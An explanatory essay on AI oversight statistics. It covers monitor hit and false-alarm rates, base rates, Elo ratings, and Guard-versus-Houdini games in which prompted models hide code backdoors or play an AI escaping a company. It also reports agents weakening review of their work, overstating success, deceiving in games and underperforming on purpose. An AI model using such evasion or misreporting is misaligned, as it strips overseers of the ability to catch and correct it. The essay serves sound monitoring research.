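# How small advantages between AI monitors and evading models grow over repeated episodes

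## Monitored episodes and what counts as an advantage

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software. The people who deploy an agent usually cannot be sure that it will follow its instructions every time. A common safeguard is a monitor, which is a second model, a person or both, that examines the agent's work and judges whether it contains forbidden behaviour. Most agents probably do nothing forbidden in most tasks. An evader is an agent that tries to complete a forbidden action without getting caught.

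If an agent or its monitor is slightly better than the other on a single task, that advantage may become decisive over thousands of tasks, stay slight, or disappear. The same problem occurs in sport, where the better team often loses a single game but rarely finishes a long season behind.

The question has become practical because AI models already review more agent logs than people can read. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes manual review of every test transcript as infeasible. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to "heavily delegate" the reading of about 1,300 transcripts from a hacking incident at OpenAI to AI agents. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of API credits. Automated review has also reached ordinary users.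 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a model would by default approve or block the commands of the company's programming agent, a job that users had done by hand.

### The monitored episode

An episode is one task or session that a monitor can check. It either contains a violation or is innocent, and the monitor either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes.

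| | Monitor flags it | Monitor passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Episode contains a violation | Hit | Miss |
| Episode is innocent | False alarm | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of checked violations that the monitor flags, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of checked innocent episodes that it flags, or false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct passes. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how common violations are. The base rate is the share of all episodes that contain a violation.

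Careful checking takes money or time, so most operators run a quick routine check widely and reserve a more careful one, an audit, for a few episodes. Coverage is the share of episodes that get an audit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system of this kind. A fast classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on an action before the agent executes it, and a slower classifier, which reasons at length, checks only the actions the fast one flagged. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, the fast classifier flagged 8.5%, so about 850 went on to the slower one, which serves as the audit. Neither classifier checks file reads, text searches or edits to files inside the user's own project, so no hit rate applies to those actions.

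Anthropic counts single actions here, but an episode is usually a whole session, and the choice of unit changes the numbers considerably. After both checks, the false-alarm rate is 0.4% per action. If errors were independent, a session with 200 checked actions would still have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic can tolerate this because a false alarm normally makes the agent retry once and does not end the session.

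The base rate is the hardest of these quantities to learn, because datasets for testing monitors contain far more violations than real use does. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR warns that the frequency of the dataset's labels is not a meaningful base rate, because it searched for misbehaviour, partly by picking out runs with anomalous scores. For the same reason, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, report the hit rate at a false-alarm rate below 10% instead of F1. F1 is a popular summary of a classifier's accuracy, but it shifts with the proportion of violations in the test set.

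For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research lab Transluce had a model judge 8,600 real programming sessions. In the public part of that data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening review of its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. These figures may be low because the judge was instructed to call a case severe only on strong evidence. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review came from a single user's sessions. A base rate near 2% is therefore reasonable to use in calculations, but it is a poor estimate for another company's agents.

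Its effect on a monitor's output is large. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that point to real violations is then

$$\frac{bh}{bh+(1-b)f}.$$

METR's best monitors caught 87% of attempts to game a task's scoring at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For a monitor with those rates, the share of flags that are true depends on how common violations are, even though the monitor's ability to tell violations from innocent work stays the same. About 95% of flags are true if half the episodes are violations, 25% if 1.9% are, and under 2% if one in a thousand is.

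### Why a hit rate is not a winning percentage

A side's edge is the amount by which its chance of winning a single round exceeds an even chance. In most sports this one number describes a matchup. If one player wins 60% of rounds, the other wins 40%, and the first has an edge of ten percentage points. A monitor with a hit rate of 60% is not a 60–40 favourite in any useful sense, but treating monitoring like a sport does work for some purposes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) sets up oversight as a game with a winner and a loser and gives both sides Elo ratings, the scores used in chess.

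A monitor that flags 60% of episodes at random has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 60%, so its flags carry no information. A monitor that also catches 60% of evaders but flags only 1% of innocent episodes is far better, yet the two would look equal in a table of wins and losses against evaders.

Coverage also matters, because the hit rate describes only the violations that somebody checks. Suppose only an audit can reveal a certain kind of violation, and audits have a 60% hit rate but cover only a tenth of episodes, chosen at random. The chance of catching any one violation is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. The evader now has the advantage, with a 94% chance of escaping detection, even though the audits are just as accurate as before.

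A monitor with a 60% hit rate misses forty of every hundred violations it checks, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm those violations do. Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A single miss at the top of that scale could do more harm than all of the monitor's catches prevent, while forty misses at the bottom would only be a nuisance.

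Monitoring also differs from sport in that most rounds have no opponent. At a base rate of 1.9%, more than 98 in every 100 episodes contain no attempted misbehavior. These episodes cannot produce a hit or a miss, but they produce all of the false alarms and usually account for most of the spending on monitoring.

A monitor's strength can also change during the contest, especially when the monitor is a person. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a programming agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the automated check's rate did not decline. Combining the two would have added almost nothing, because testers blocked only six commands that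 the automated check allowed. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison measures only how many dangerous commands were blocked, so a checker that blocked every command, safe or dangerous, would have scored 100%.

### Moving the alarm threshold

That last point applies generally, because the operator of a monitor can usually choose its hit rate. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a scoring function plus a threshold. The function gives each piece of agent activity a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in their experiments, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent work. At one extreme the monitor flags everything and so catches every violation, and at the other it raises no alarms at all, including false ones.

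The threshold often depends on how many false alarms staff can review. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false-alarm rate of around 5% during an evaluation and set its threshold accordingly. NIST, which averages the confidence of several AI reviewers on a ten-point scale, reported cases with an average of 5 or more. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests with newer models and found the same tradeoff, in which trying to catch more of the real problems produced more false alarms to review. METR also found that many of its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. For those monitors, moving the threshold from 4 to 6 would change very little.

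Anthropic's fast check alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and flags 8.5% of innocent ones. When a slower check reviews the actions that the fast check flags, the system misses 17% and flags 0.4%. Adding the second check moves both rates in the same direction as raising a threshold would, because an action now has to look bad twice. The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms that reach it, but it also lets through about one in nine of the real violations that the fast check caught.

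Those rates give the following counts for 10,000 episodes with a base rate of 1.9%. The counts are only illustrative, because the error rates come from single actions and the base rate comes from whole sessions.

| Out of 10,000 episodes, 190 with violations | Fast check alone | Fast check, then slow check |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 177 | 158 |
| Misses | 13 | 32 |
| False alarms | 834 | 39 |
| Share of flags that are true | 18% | 80% |

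If we count only violations, the fast check does better against an evader, who is more than two and a half times as likely to get past the slower check. But more than four in five of the fast check's flags are false, so it looks nearly useless to someone who has to read them.

Putting a price on errors settles the matter, at least on paper. Suppose that one miss costs as much as *L* false alarms. Moving from the stricter alarm to the looser one raises the hit rate by Δ*h* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*f*, and the move pays when

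$$L > \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}.$$

Here Δ*f* is 8.1 percentage points and Δ*h* is 10.4, so at a base rate of 1.9% the looser alarm is better if a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a leaked credential is surely that bad, unlike missing an untidy edit. If only one episode in a thousand contained a violation, the break-even point would rise to nearly 780 times. Which monitor is better can therefore change when the base rate falls or the agent moves to more sensitive work, even if neither monitor gets better or worse.

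These thresholds are less exact than they look. Anthropic measured its misses on only 52 real dangerous actions, because such a case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice. With 52 cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rates are much more precise because they come from 10,000 actions. This imbalance is common in monitoring, since violations are much rarer than innocent episodes.

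### Three ways in which rounds add up

Even with a fixed threshold and agreed costs, who comes out ahead over many episodes depends on how the episodes combine into a result, not only on the rate per episode.

Under the majority rule, whoever wins more rounds wins the series, as in a best-of-seven playoff. Under the single-event rule, the contest ends at the first event of a specified kind, either an undetected violation or a catch. With pooled evidence, the operator combines the flags and passes from many episodes by one model to judge whether that model is breaking rules at all.

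Engels and colleagues give an example of the single-event rule in their study of chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. The chain holds only if every link holds, so they multiply the links' success probabilities. Five links that each hold 90% of the time give a chain that holds 59% of the time.

The effect of the same edge depends on the rule. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of violations and the rounds are independent. Over 101 attempted violations, it has about a 98% chance of catching more than it misses, which is what the majority rule requires. If a single undetected violation is enough for the evader, the monitor has to catch every attempt, and its chance of doing so over just ten attempts is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. If a single catch is enough for the monitor, because the operator then withdraws the model,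 the evader has about a 0.01% chance of surviving ten attempts.

When evidence is pooled across episodes, a 60% detection rate is meaningful only in comparison with the false-alarm rate. If the monitor also flags 60% of innocent episodes, even ten thousand flags and passes provide no evidence about whether the model breaks the rules. If it flags 5% of innocent episodes, a handful of episodes will usually be enough to expose a model that breaks the rules every time.

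## Expressing an advantage as a rating

A winning percentage describes only one matchup. If a monitor catches one evader in 60% of attempts, we can't use that figure to predict how often it will catch a second evader, even if we know that the second is better than the first. Rating systems, best known from chess, give every player a number. The difference between two players' numbers, called the rating gap, determines the predicted chance that one beats the other, even if they have never played each other.

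### From odds to rating points

The most widely used system takes its name from Arpad Elo, who designed it for chess. The model of winning underneath it is older. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1928 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. In this model every player has a positive strength π, and player *i* beats player *j* with a probability equal to *i*'s share of their combined strength:

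$$p_{ij}=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

The odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are then π*ᵢ*/π*ⱼ*, so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A is a 6-to-1 favourite over C under the model, with an 86% chance of winning.

Real players may not behave this way, but there is a decent argument for assuming they do, which Hamilton and colleagues credit to Jech. Suppose A and C never play each other, so we can compare them only through B. We count a point for A when A beats B and B beats C, count a point for C when C beats B and B beats A, and ignore other results. The ratio of A's points to C's points is then A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C.

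Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Define a player's rating as *R* = 400 log₁₀ π. The ratio of two strengths becomes 10 raised to the rating gap over 400, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes Elo's:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\pi_j/\pi_i}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

*Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) points out that the 400 and the base of 10 are conventions. They only set the size of a point. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Adding 100 points to everyone's rating doesn't change any predictions.

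| Chance of winning a round | Rating gap in points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 7 |
| 52% | 14 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 64% | 100 |
| 76% | 200 |
| 91% | 400 |
| 99% | 798 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 |

Near even strength, raising the win rate by one percentage point adds about 7 rating points. Each percentage point is worth more at the extremes. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as many rating points as going from 50% to 91%. This suits monitoring quite well, because a monitor that misses one violation in a thousand is far better than one that misses one in a hundred.

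### Updating a rating after a game

Elo's system adjusts ratings one game at a time. Let *E* be the predicted chance that a player wins, and let *S* be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The new rating is

$$R'=R+K(S-E),$$

and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The constant *K* sets how far one result moves a rating. Elo himself used 16 or 32, according to Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*.

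A player rated 1,514 has a 52% chance of beating one rated 1,500. With *K* at 16, the favourite gains 16 × 0.48, or 7.7 points, for a win and loses 8.3 for a defeat. If the ratings are right, these gains and losses cancel out on average. An upset moves ratings much more. A player who wins as a 400-point underdog gains 14.5 points, while the favourite would have gained only 1.5 for winning.

This rule tracks changes in players' strength well but measures small gaps poorly. In the example, a single win by the favourite widens the gap from 14 points to more than 29. If those two players met only each other, their measured gap would keep varying around the true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points, however many games they played. Cutting *K* to 1 would only reduce the standard deviation to about 13 points. To measure a 14-point gap, an analyst has to fit one set of ratings to all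 the games at once, which makes sense only while neither player's strength is changing.

When a game ends in a draw, analysts usually set *S* to one half. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, in splitting each tie into two results of half weight. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between things that AI models build, also scores a draw as half a win. This loses information, because a player who draws every game gets the same rating as one who wins half and loses half against the same opponents. In monitoring, the nearest thing to a draw might be an attempt that the evader abandons, or a verdict of "unclear" that goes to a person. A monitor whose rounds all ended like that would be rated no higher than one that lets half of all violations through. Some versions of Bradley–Terry have a separate parameter for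 draws, but monitoring data is probably easier to read if the analyst reports the share of each outcome.

### How many rounds a small gap takes

The share of rounds that a player wins in a sample differs from the true chance by luck. The typical size of that error, the standard error, is 0.5/√*n* for *n* independent rounds between nearly even players. One rating point is worth 0.144 percentage points there, so in rating points the standard error is

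$$\frac{0.5/\sqrt n}{0.00144}\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt n}.$$

After 100 rounds, the standard error is about 35 points. By the common convention that a difference must exceed two standard errors to count as significant, 100 rounds are just enough to tell a 60% player from an even one. For a 52% player, setting 2 × 347/√*n* equal to 14 points gives about 2,500 rounds. The number of rounds needed is roughly one divided by the square of the edge, where the edge is the win rate minus 50%. Halving the edge therefore quadruples the number of rounds, and a 51% player needs about 10,000.

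Even with 2,500 rounds, a player who truly wins 52% of them will score above the two-standard-error line only about half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. Getting above the line 80% of the time takes about 5,000 rounds.

For a monitor, each checked violation counts as one round, and violations are rare. At a base rate of 1.9%, collecting 2,500 of them would take roughly 130,000 episodes. Anthropic measured its monitor's misses on 52 real dangerous actions, which is enough to estimate a rating only to within about 125 points either way.

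Large leaderboards collect enough comparisons to reach this precision. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, analysed a copy of the Chatbot Arena data containing 129 models with about 23,000 comparisons each, which by the formula above should fix a rating to within 4 or 5 points. Where each game costs money, it helps to concentrate games on the pairs that are still in doubt. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is done on Game Arena, where language models play ten different games against each other. A pair of models gets its full quota of games until the ratings indicate with 95% confidence which is stronger, and the quota then shrinks towards zero. This cut the number of games by 61.9% in the eight two-player contests. The reduction comes from lopsided pairs. Two models only 14 points apart would need around 1,700 games against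 each other to reach 95% confidence, though results against shared opponents would also help.

### Guards and Houdinis

Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings to study how oversight changes as models become more capable. In each of their games, a Guard, which acts as the monitor, tries to stop a Houdini, a model instructed to defeat oversight. Fourteen language models played both roles in nearly all pairings, and the researchers calculated the share of games each Guard won against each Houdini. They then gave every model two ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini, choosing the set of ratings that made the observed results most probable. These ratings summarize up to 196 win rates in at most 28 numbers.

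They compared these ratings with each model's Chatbot Arena score, which they used as a measure of general ability. Chatbot Arena is a site where people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The scores ranged from 1,103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,377 for ChatGPT-4o, a gap at which voters should prefer the stronger model about 83% of the time.

Their hypothesis was that skill at a particular game depends on general ability *g* in three stages:

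$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2.\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold *g*₁, a model is too weak to play the game at all, and a little more general ability makes no difference. Above *g*₂, it already plays as well as the game allows, as any competent adult does at noughts and crosses. Between the two thresholds, the slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. If α is 0.5, 100 extra points of general ability add 50 points in the game, which raises the model's chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50% to 57%.

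All three stages appeared in a simple test game in which players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. To decide whether the data from the oversight games justified the flat stages or only a straight line, the researchers used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

| Game | Guard's rating as ability rises | Houdini's rating as ability rises | Who gained more |
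|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply | Rises | Guard |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | Houdini |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | Guard |

In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify and vote out one hidden opponent (the Houdini), who eliminates a villager each night. Engels and colleagues tried only this configuration, and a different number of players could change the slopes.

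In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a Guard judges who is right. A Guard that guesses is right half the time, so winning half of its debates shows no skill. The table shows the result for TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people often hold false beliefs. The pattern was similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither side's rating changed much. The experiment used only 20 questions from each set.

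Backdoor Code is the one game in which the evading side gained more from added general ability. The Houdini has to hide a fault in a working program, and the Guard decides, by a majority of five separate judgments, whether the program contains hidden behaviour. The Guards started well ahead, and even the strongest Houdinis had trouble beating the weakest Guards more than half the time. But a lead shrinks as both sides improve if the other side's line is steeper. Suppose, for illustration, that the Guard leads by 300 points, its slope is 0.2 and the Houdini's is 1. Every 100 points of general ability added to both sides then cuts the lead by 80, so the lead is gone after 375 points.

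The steep slope is less alarming than it looks because it reflects skill at programming rather than at concealment. A Houdini in this game also lost if its altered program failed the ordinary tests or if the hidden fault did not work. Stronger models produced more programs that passed the tests and had a working fault, but these programs were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from weaker models that did the same. If that pattern held, the Houdini's line would flatten once nearly all of its programs worked, because its win rate could never exceed the share of working programs that Guards miss. The data cannot show whether the pattern holds for much stronger models.

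In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates the story and decides after five turns whether the AI escaped. Houdinis of all abilities used roughly the same strategies, which may be why the stronger ones won no more often. The outcome also depended on what the narrator treated as plausible. The narrator reused some story elements, such as an invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, who appears in 12% of the transcripts. Each pair of models played 50 games, so the result for a single pair has a standard error of at least 49 rating points. Pooling a Guard's games against all 13 available Houdinis reduces this to about 14 at best.

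Engels and colleagues ran most of these experiments between February and April 2025, and later models have superseded all the ones they tested. The fitted lines cover a range of only 274 points, and today's models lie well outside it. The direction of a slope might still hold for them, but there is little reason to trust its exact value, and even less to trust the level of any rating. The researchers also used the lines to calculate how long chains of overseers might hold, so those calculations have the same uncertainty.

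Guard ratings, like hit rates, also ignore false alarms. Under the definition of a win used in Backdoor Code, every program that reaches the Guard contains a hidden fault, so false alarms never count against it. This could make ratings misleading, as Anthropic's two-stage check shows. Based on misses alone, the fast check would rate 460 points above its opponents. Adding the slower check would lower the rating to 275, even though fewer false alarms would make the system much more useful to the people who read its flags. Monitors' ratings are comparable only if the monitors have the same false-alarm rate.

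### Problems with the ability scale

Chatbot Arena scores measure how much people like a model's answers, and people may like the answers of a model that isn't very capable. Engels and colleagues suspected that this caused some odd results among weaker models in their counting game. They call the scores imperfect and cite a 2025 critique by Singh and colleagues, *The leaderboard illusion*. Selective publication can also inflate scores. If a developer could enter ten equally good versions of a model and publish only the best score, and each score had a standard error of 5 points, luck would raise the published score by about 8 points on average.

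Random errors in the ability scores make every fitted slope look flatter than it is, but they should not change which side gained more. The Guard and Houdini lines in a game use the same scores for the same models, so random errors should shrink both slopes in about the same proportion. Errors that favour one role are more worrying. For example, voters may well reward persuasive writing, and persuasiveness probably helps a Houdini in Mafia more than it helps a Guard checking code.

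### Evaders that do not try their hardest

The Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to evade. The researchers left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which often refused to play Wargames. A model that plays without trying hard is more difficult to spot, and its low effort can make the stronger side look weaker. Suppose an evader would win 60% of rounds if it always tried, but it makes no real attempt in a fifth of them and loses those. It then wins 48% overall, so its rating appears to be 14 points below the monitor's when it should be 70 points above.

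Newer models differ widely in their willingness to deceive. In the game from *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and the others do not. The informed agent deceived the others in 6% of runs when it was GPT-5.6 Terra, and in all runs when it was Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6. Knowing which company made a model did little to predict its rate, since GPT models ranged from 6% to 90%. A low evasion rating can therefore mean that a model is bad at evasion or that it seldom attempts it, and only a lack of ability would reassure an operator who expects someone else to retrain the model.

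Engels and colleagues suggest training models to be adversarial instead of prompting them, but they could not do this for every model on their list because many were proprietary. Research on the board game Go gives some idea of the difference training could make. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 rating points over a player stronger than any human, yet the program loses to amateurs. A monitor's record against general-purpose models may be an equally poor guide to its chances against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

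### Cycles

The Go result also violates the central assumption of a rating, that the higher-rated player is more likely to win. An amateur beats the specialised program, which beats KataGo, which beats the amateur. No three ratings can reproduce this cycle, because each winner would need a higher rating than the player it beats. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities only if, for every three players, the logarithms of the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. If A is rock, B is scissors and C is paper, all three logarithms are positive. Elo gives the three moves equal ratings and predicts an even chance in every match, although paper always beats rock.

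A milder cycle appeared among programs from the development of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go player. Balduzzi and colleagues compared Zen, an older program, with two versions of AlphaGo, one using only its "value" network and the other only its "policy" network.

| Pairing | Observed | Elo's prediction | Prediction with extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
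| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from a multidimensional rating, which gives every player two further numbers, *a* and *b*. With ratings *r* measured on a natural logarithmic scale, the log-odds that *i* beats *j* become

$$r_i-r_j+(a_ib_j-b_ia_j).$$

The term in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, as it should, and it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at once. Rock, paper and scissors, for example, are equally spaced around a circle when the extra numbers are plotted as coordinates on a plane.

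*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that cycles also make ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, all three players end up with the same rating. If A and C never meet, A ends up 70 points above B and B 70 points above C, so the ratings give A a 69% chance of beating C, when the true chance is 40%. This error comes from the schedule, so playing more games on the same schedule does not reduce it.

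Monitors never play other monitors, so a three-way cycle cannot arise between monitors and evaders, but an equivalent problem can arise with at least two of each. Suppose monitor A catches evader X 80% of the time and evader Y 40% of the time, while monitor B does the reverse. Both monitors then get the same rating, as do both evaders, and the ratings wrongly predict a 60% catch rate for all four pairings. Separate ratings for each role don't fix this. An operator who looked only at the ratings would think the monitors were interchangeable and might drop one to save money, leaving one of the evaders with a 60% chance of escape.

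### Ratings that separate the skills

Several other projects rate deceiving and detecting separately, mostly in hidden-role party games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play the video game *Among Us* and gave them a "Deception Elo". Their post introducing the work suggests that frontier models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting. In the Mafia games of Engels and colleagues, detection improved more with ability than deception did. The two results come from different games and different models, and together they suggest that a game's rules strongly affect which side benefits from ability. Mirakhor (2026) questions whether winning reflects deception at all, and asks players at fixed points what they believe in order to measure deception and detection apart from the final result. The project covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games.

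Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, went furthest towards a formula. In their four-player version of Mafia, a detective knows who the mafioso is and must convince a villager, while the mafioso tries to talk the villager out of it. They model the mafioso's chance *p* of winning as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=v\,(m-d),$$

where *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and *v* is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If *v* were the same for every villager, this would be the Elo formula in other units. Because *v* multiplies the gap, it behaves unlike any rating. A villager with a *v* of zero votes at random, and the skill of the other two makes no difference. Raising *v* helps the town when the detective is the more convincing speaker, but it helps the mafioso when the mafioso is. An attentive judge who hears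 mostly from the better liar does worse than one who tosses a coin.

Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games among ten models. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time as the villager, against 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model in general, so general ability can be a poor guide to choosing a monitor. On combinations of models left out of the fitting, the formula's squared error was 77% lower than that of always forecasting 50%. The errors were largest where the mafioso was a strong favourite, which is where an operator would most want a reliable forecast.

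Each extra number per player takes more data to estimate. Tang and colleagues tested whether results in eight real datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena, follow the Bradley–Terry model, and rejected it for every one. Yet plain Elo often forecast the next result better than more flexible systems did. In tennis, where most pairs of players rarely or never meet, it easily beat a method that tracked each pair's record. The more flexible systems did better on the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 competitors and an average of nearly 180 games per pair. Chatbot Arena has about as many comparisons per pair, but the extra numbers didn't improve forecasts there, so its models probably do not form strong cycles. With 50 games per pair, as in Wargames, one rating per role will probably forecast better, unless some evaders have trained against a particular monitor.

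## Contests settled by the majority of rounds

A rating gap determines the chance of winning one round. The chance of winning a majority of rounds also depends on how many are played. With a gap too small to notice in ten rounds, the higher-rated side can still win a series of several thousand almost every time.

### The square-root law

Suppose the favourite wins each round with probability 0.5 + *e*, where *e* is the edge, and the rounds are independent. After *n* rounds the favourite leads by 2*en* wins on average, but the actual lead varies by luck. Each round moves the lead up or down by one, so the standard deviation of that change is very nearly 1. The variances of independent rounds add, so the standard deviation of the lead after *n* rounds is about √*n*.

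The favourite loses the series only if bad luck wipes out the whole average lead, and that lead is 2*en*/√*n*, or 2*e*√*n*, standard deviations wide. Over more than a few dozen rounds, the lead closely follows a bell curve, so

$$P(\text{favourite wins the series})\approx\Phi(2e\sqrt n),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its middle.

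A player who wins 52% of rounds has an average lead of only 4 wins after 101 rounds, with a standard deviation of 10, and so wins the series about 66% of the time. Over 1,001 rounds, the average lead is 40, the standard deviation is 32, and the chance of winning the series is 90%. Over 2,501 rounds, the average lead is 100, the standard deviation is 50, and the chance is 98%.

| Chance of winning a round | Best of 7 | 101 rounds | 1,001 rounds | 2,501 rounds | 10,001 rounds |
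|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% | 84% | 98% |
| 52% | 54% | 66% | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 61% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 71% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Because the edge is multiplied by the square root of the number of rounds, a player with half the edge needs four times as many rounds for the same chance of winning the series. For example, a player who wins 51% of rounds needs 10,001 rounds to match the chance that a 52% player has over 2,501. It takes about 1/*e*² rounds both to make an edge of *e* decisive and to measure it, and the favourite wins a series of that length 98% of the time.

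The formula assumes that the chance of winning a round stays constant and that rounds are independent. Neither assumption quite holds in sport. *Conditional probability and the length of a championship series* found that the lengths of real series in baseball, basketball and hockey vary too much to fit a constant chance. If rounds tend to go the same way, a series provides less information than its length suggests.

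### Points, games, sets and matches

In tennis, points make up games, games make up sets, and sets make up a match. The stronger player's advantage grows at each level.

To win a game, the server needs at least four points and a lead of two. Let *p* be the server's chance of winning a point and *q* the chance of losing it. The server can win by four points to none, with probability *p*⁴, by four to one, with probability 4*p*⁴*q*, or by four to two, with probability 10*p*⁴*q*². Otherwise the score may reach three points each, known as deuce, with probability 20*p*³*q*³. From deuce, the server wins the game by taking the next two points and loses it by dropping both, while a split brings the score back to deuce. The chance *D* of winning from deuce therefore satisfies *D* = *p*² + 2*pqD*, which gives *D* = *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²). The chance of winning the game is

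$$g=p^4(1+4q+10q^2)+20p^3q^3\cdot\frac{p^2}{p^2+q^2}.$$

A tennis server who wins 52% of points wins the game without going to deuce 38.2% of the time. The game reaches deuce 31.1% of the time, and the server wins 54% of those games. The server therefore wins 55% of all games, so an edge of two percentage points on each point becomes an edge of five percentage points on each game.

In *Probability of Winning at Tennis I. Theory and Data*, Newton and Keller (2005) extended this calculation to sets and matches by working out the probability of each score from the scores that can come just before it. By their formulas, a player who wins 52% of points, whether serving or receiving, wins 64% of sets, 70% of best-of-three matches and 75% of best-of-five matches. They also proved that serving first gives no advantage in a set or a match.

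This amplification comes mostly from the number of points in a tennis match. Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *"Game, Set, Match" Double Delight Watching a Grand Slam Tennis Match*, calculated that a best-of-five match lasts about 272 points on average if both players win half the points on their own serve. If the winner were simply whoever won more of 271 points, the square-root law would give a player who wins 52% of points a 74% chance of winning the match. Grouping the points into games and sets adds almost nothing to that chance.

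Pete Sampras's run at the 2002 US Open makes the effect look stronger than it is, because he won the tournament and his opponents' match record was therefore bound to be zero. *Monte Carlo Tennis* (Newton and Aslam, 2006) reports that his opponents won 65% of the points they served. That was enough to hold serve in more than four games out of five, but they won only 17% of sets and no matches. Sampras won 73% of the points on his serve, or roughly 54% of all points. A player who wins 54% of points should win a five-set match about 90% of the time, but seven in a row only about half the time, so another player of the same strength could easily have lost in the second week.

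Newton and Aslam also simulated matches in which winning or losing a point changed the chance of winning the next one. The results stayed close to the formulas even when these effects were fairly strong.

### A match as a decision that can be wrong

Peña and colleagues treat a tennis match as a statistical procedure for deciding which player is better. If one player wins 60% of service points and the other wins 55%, the better player wins 67% of sets and 79.5% of matches, with matches averaging about 255 points. The procedure therefore has an error rate of about one in five.

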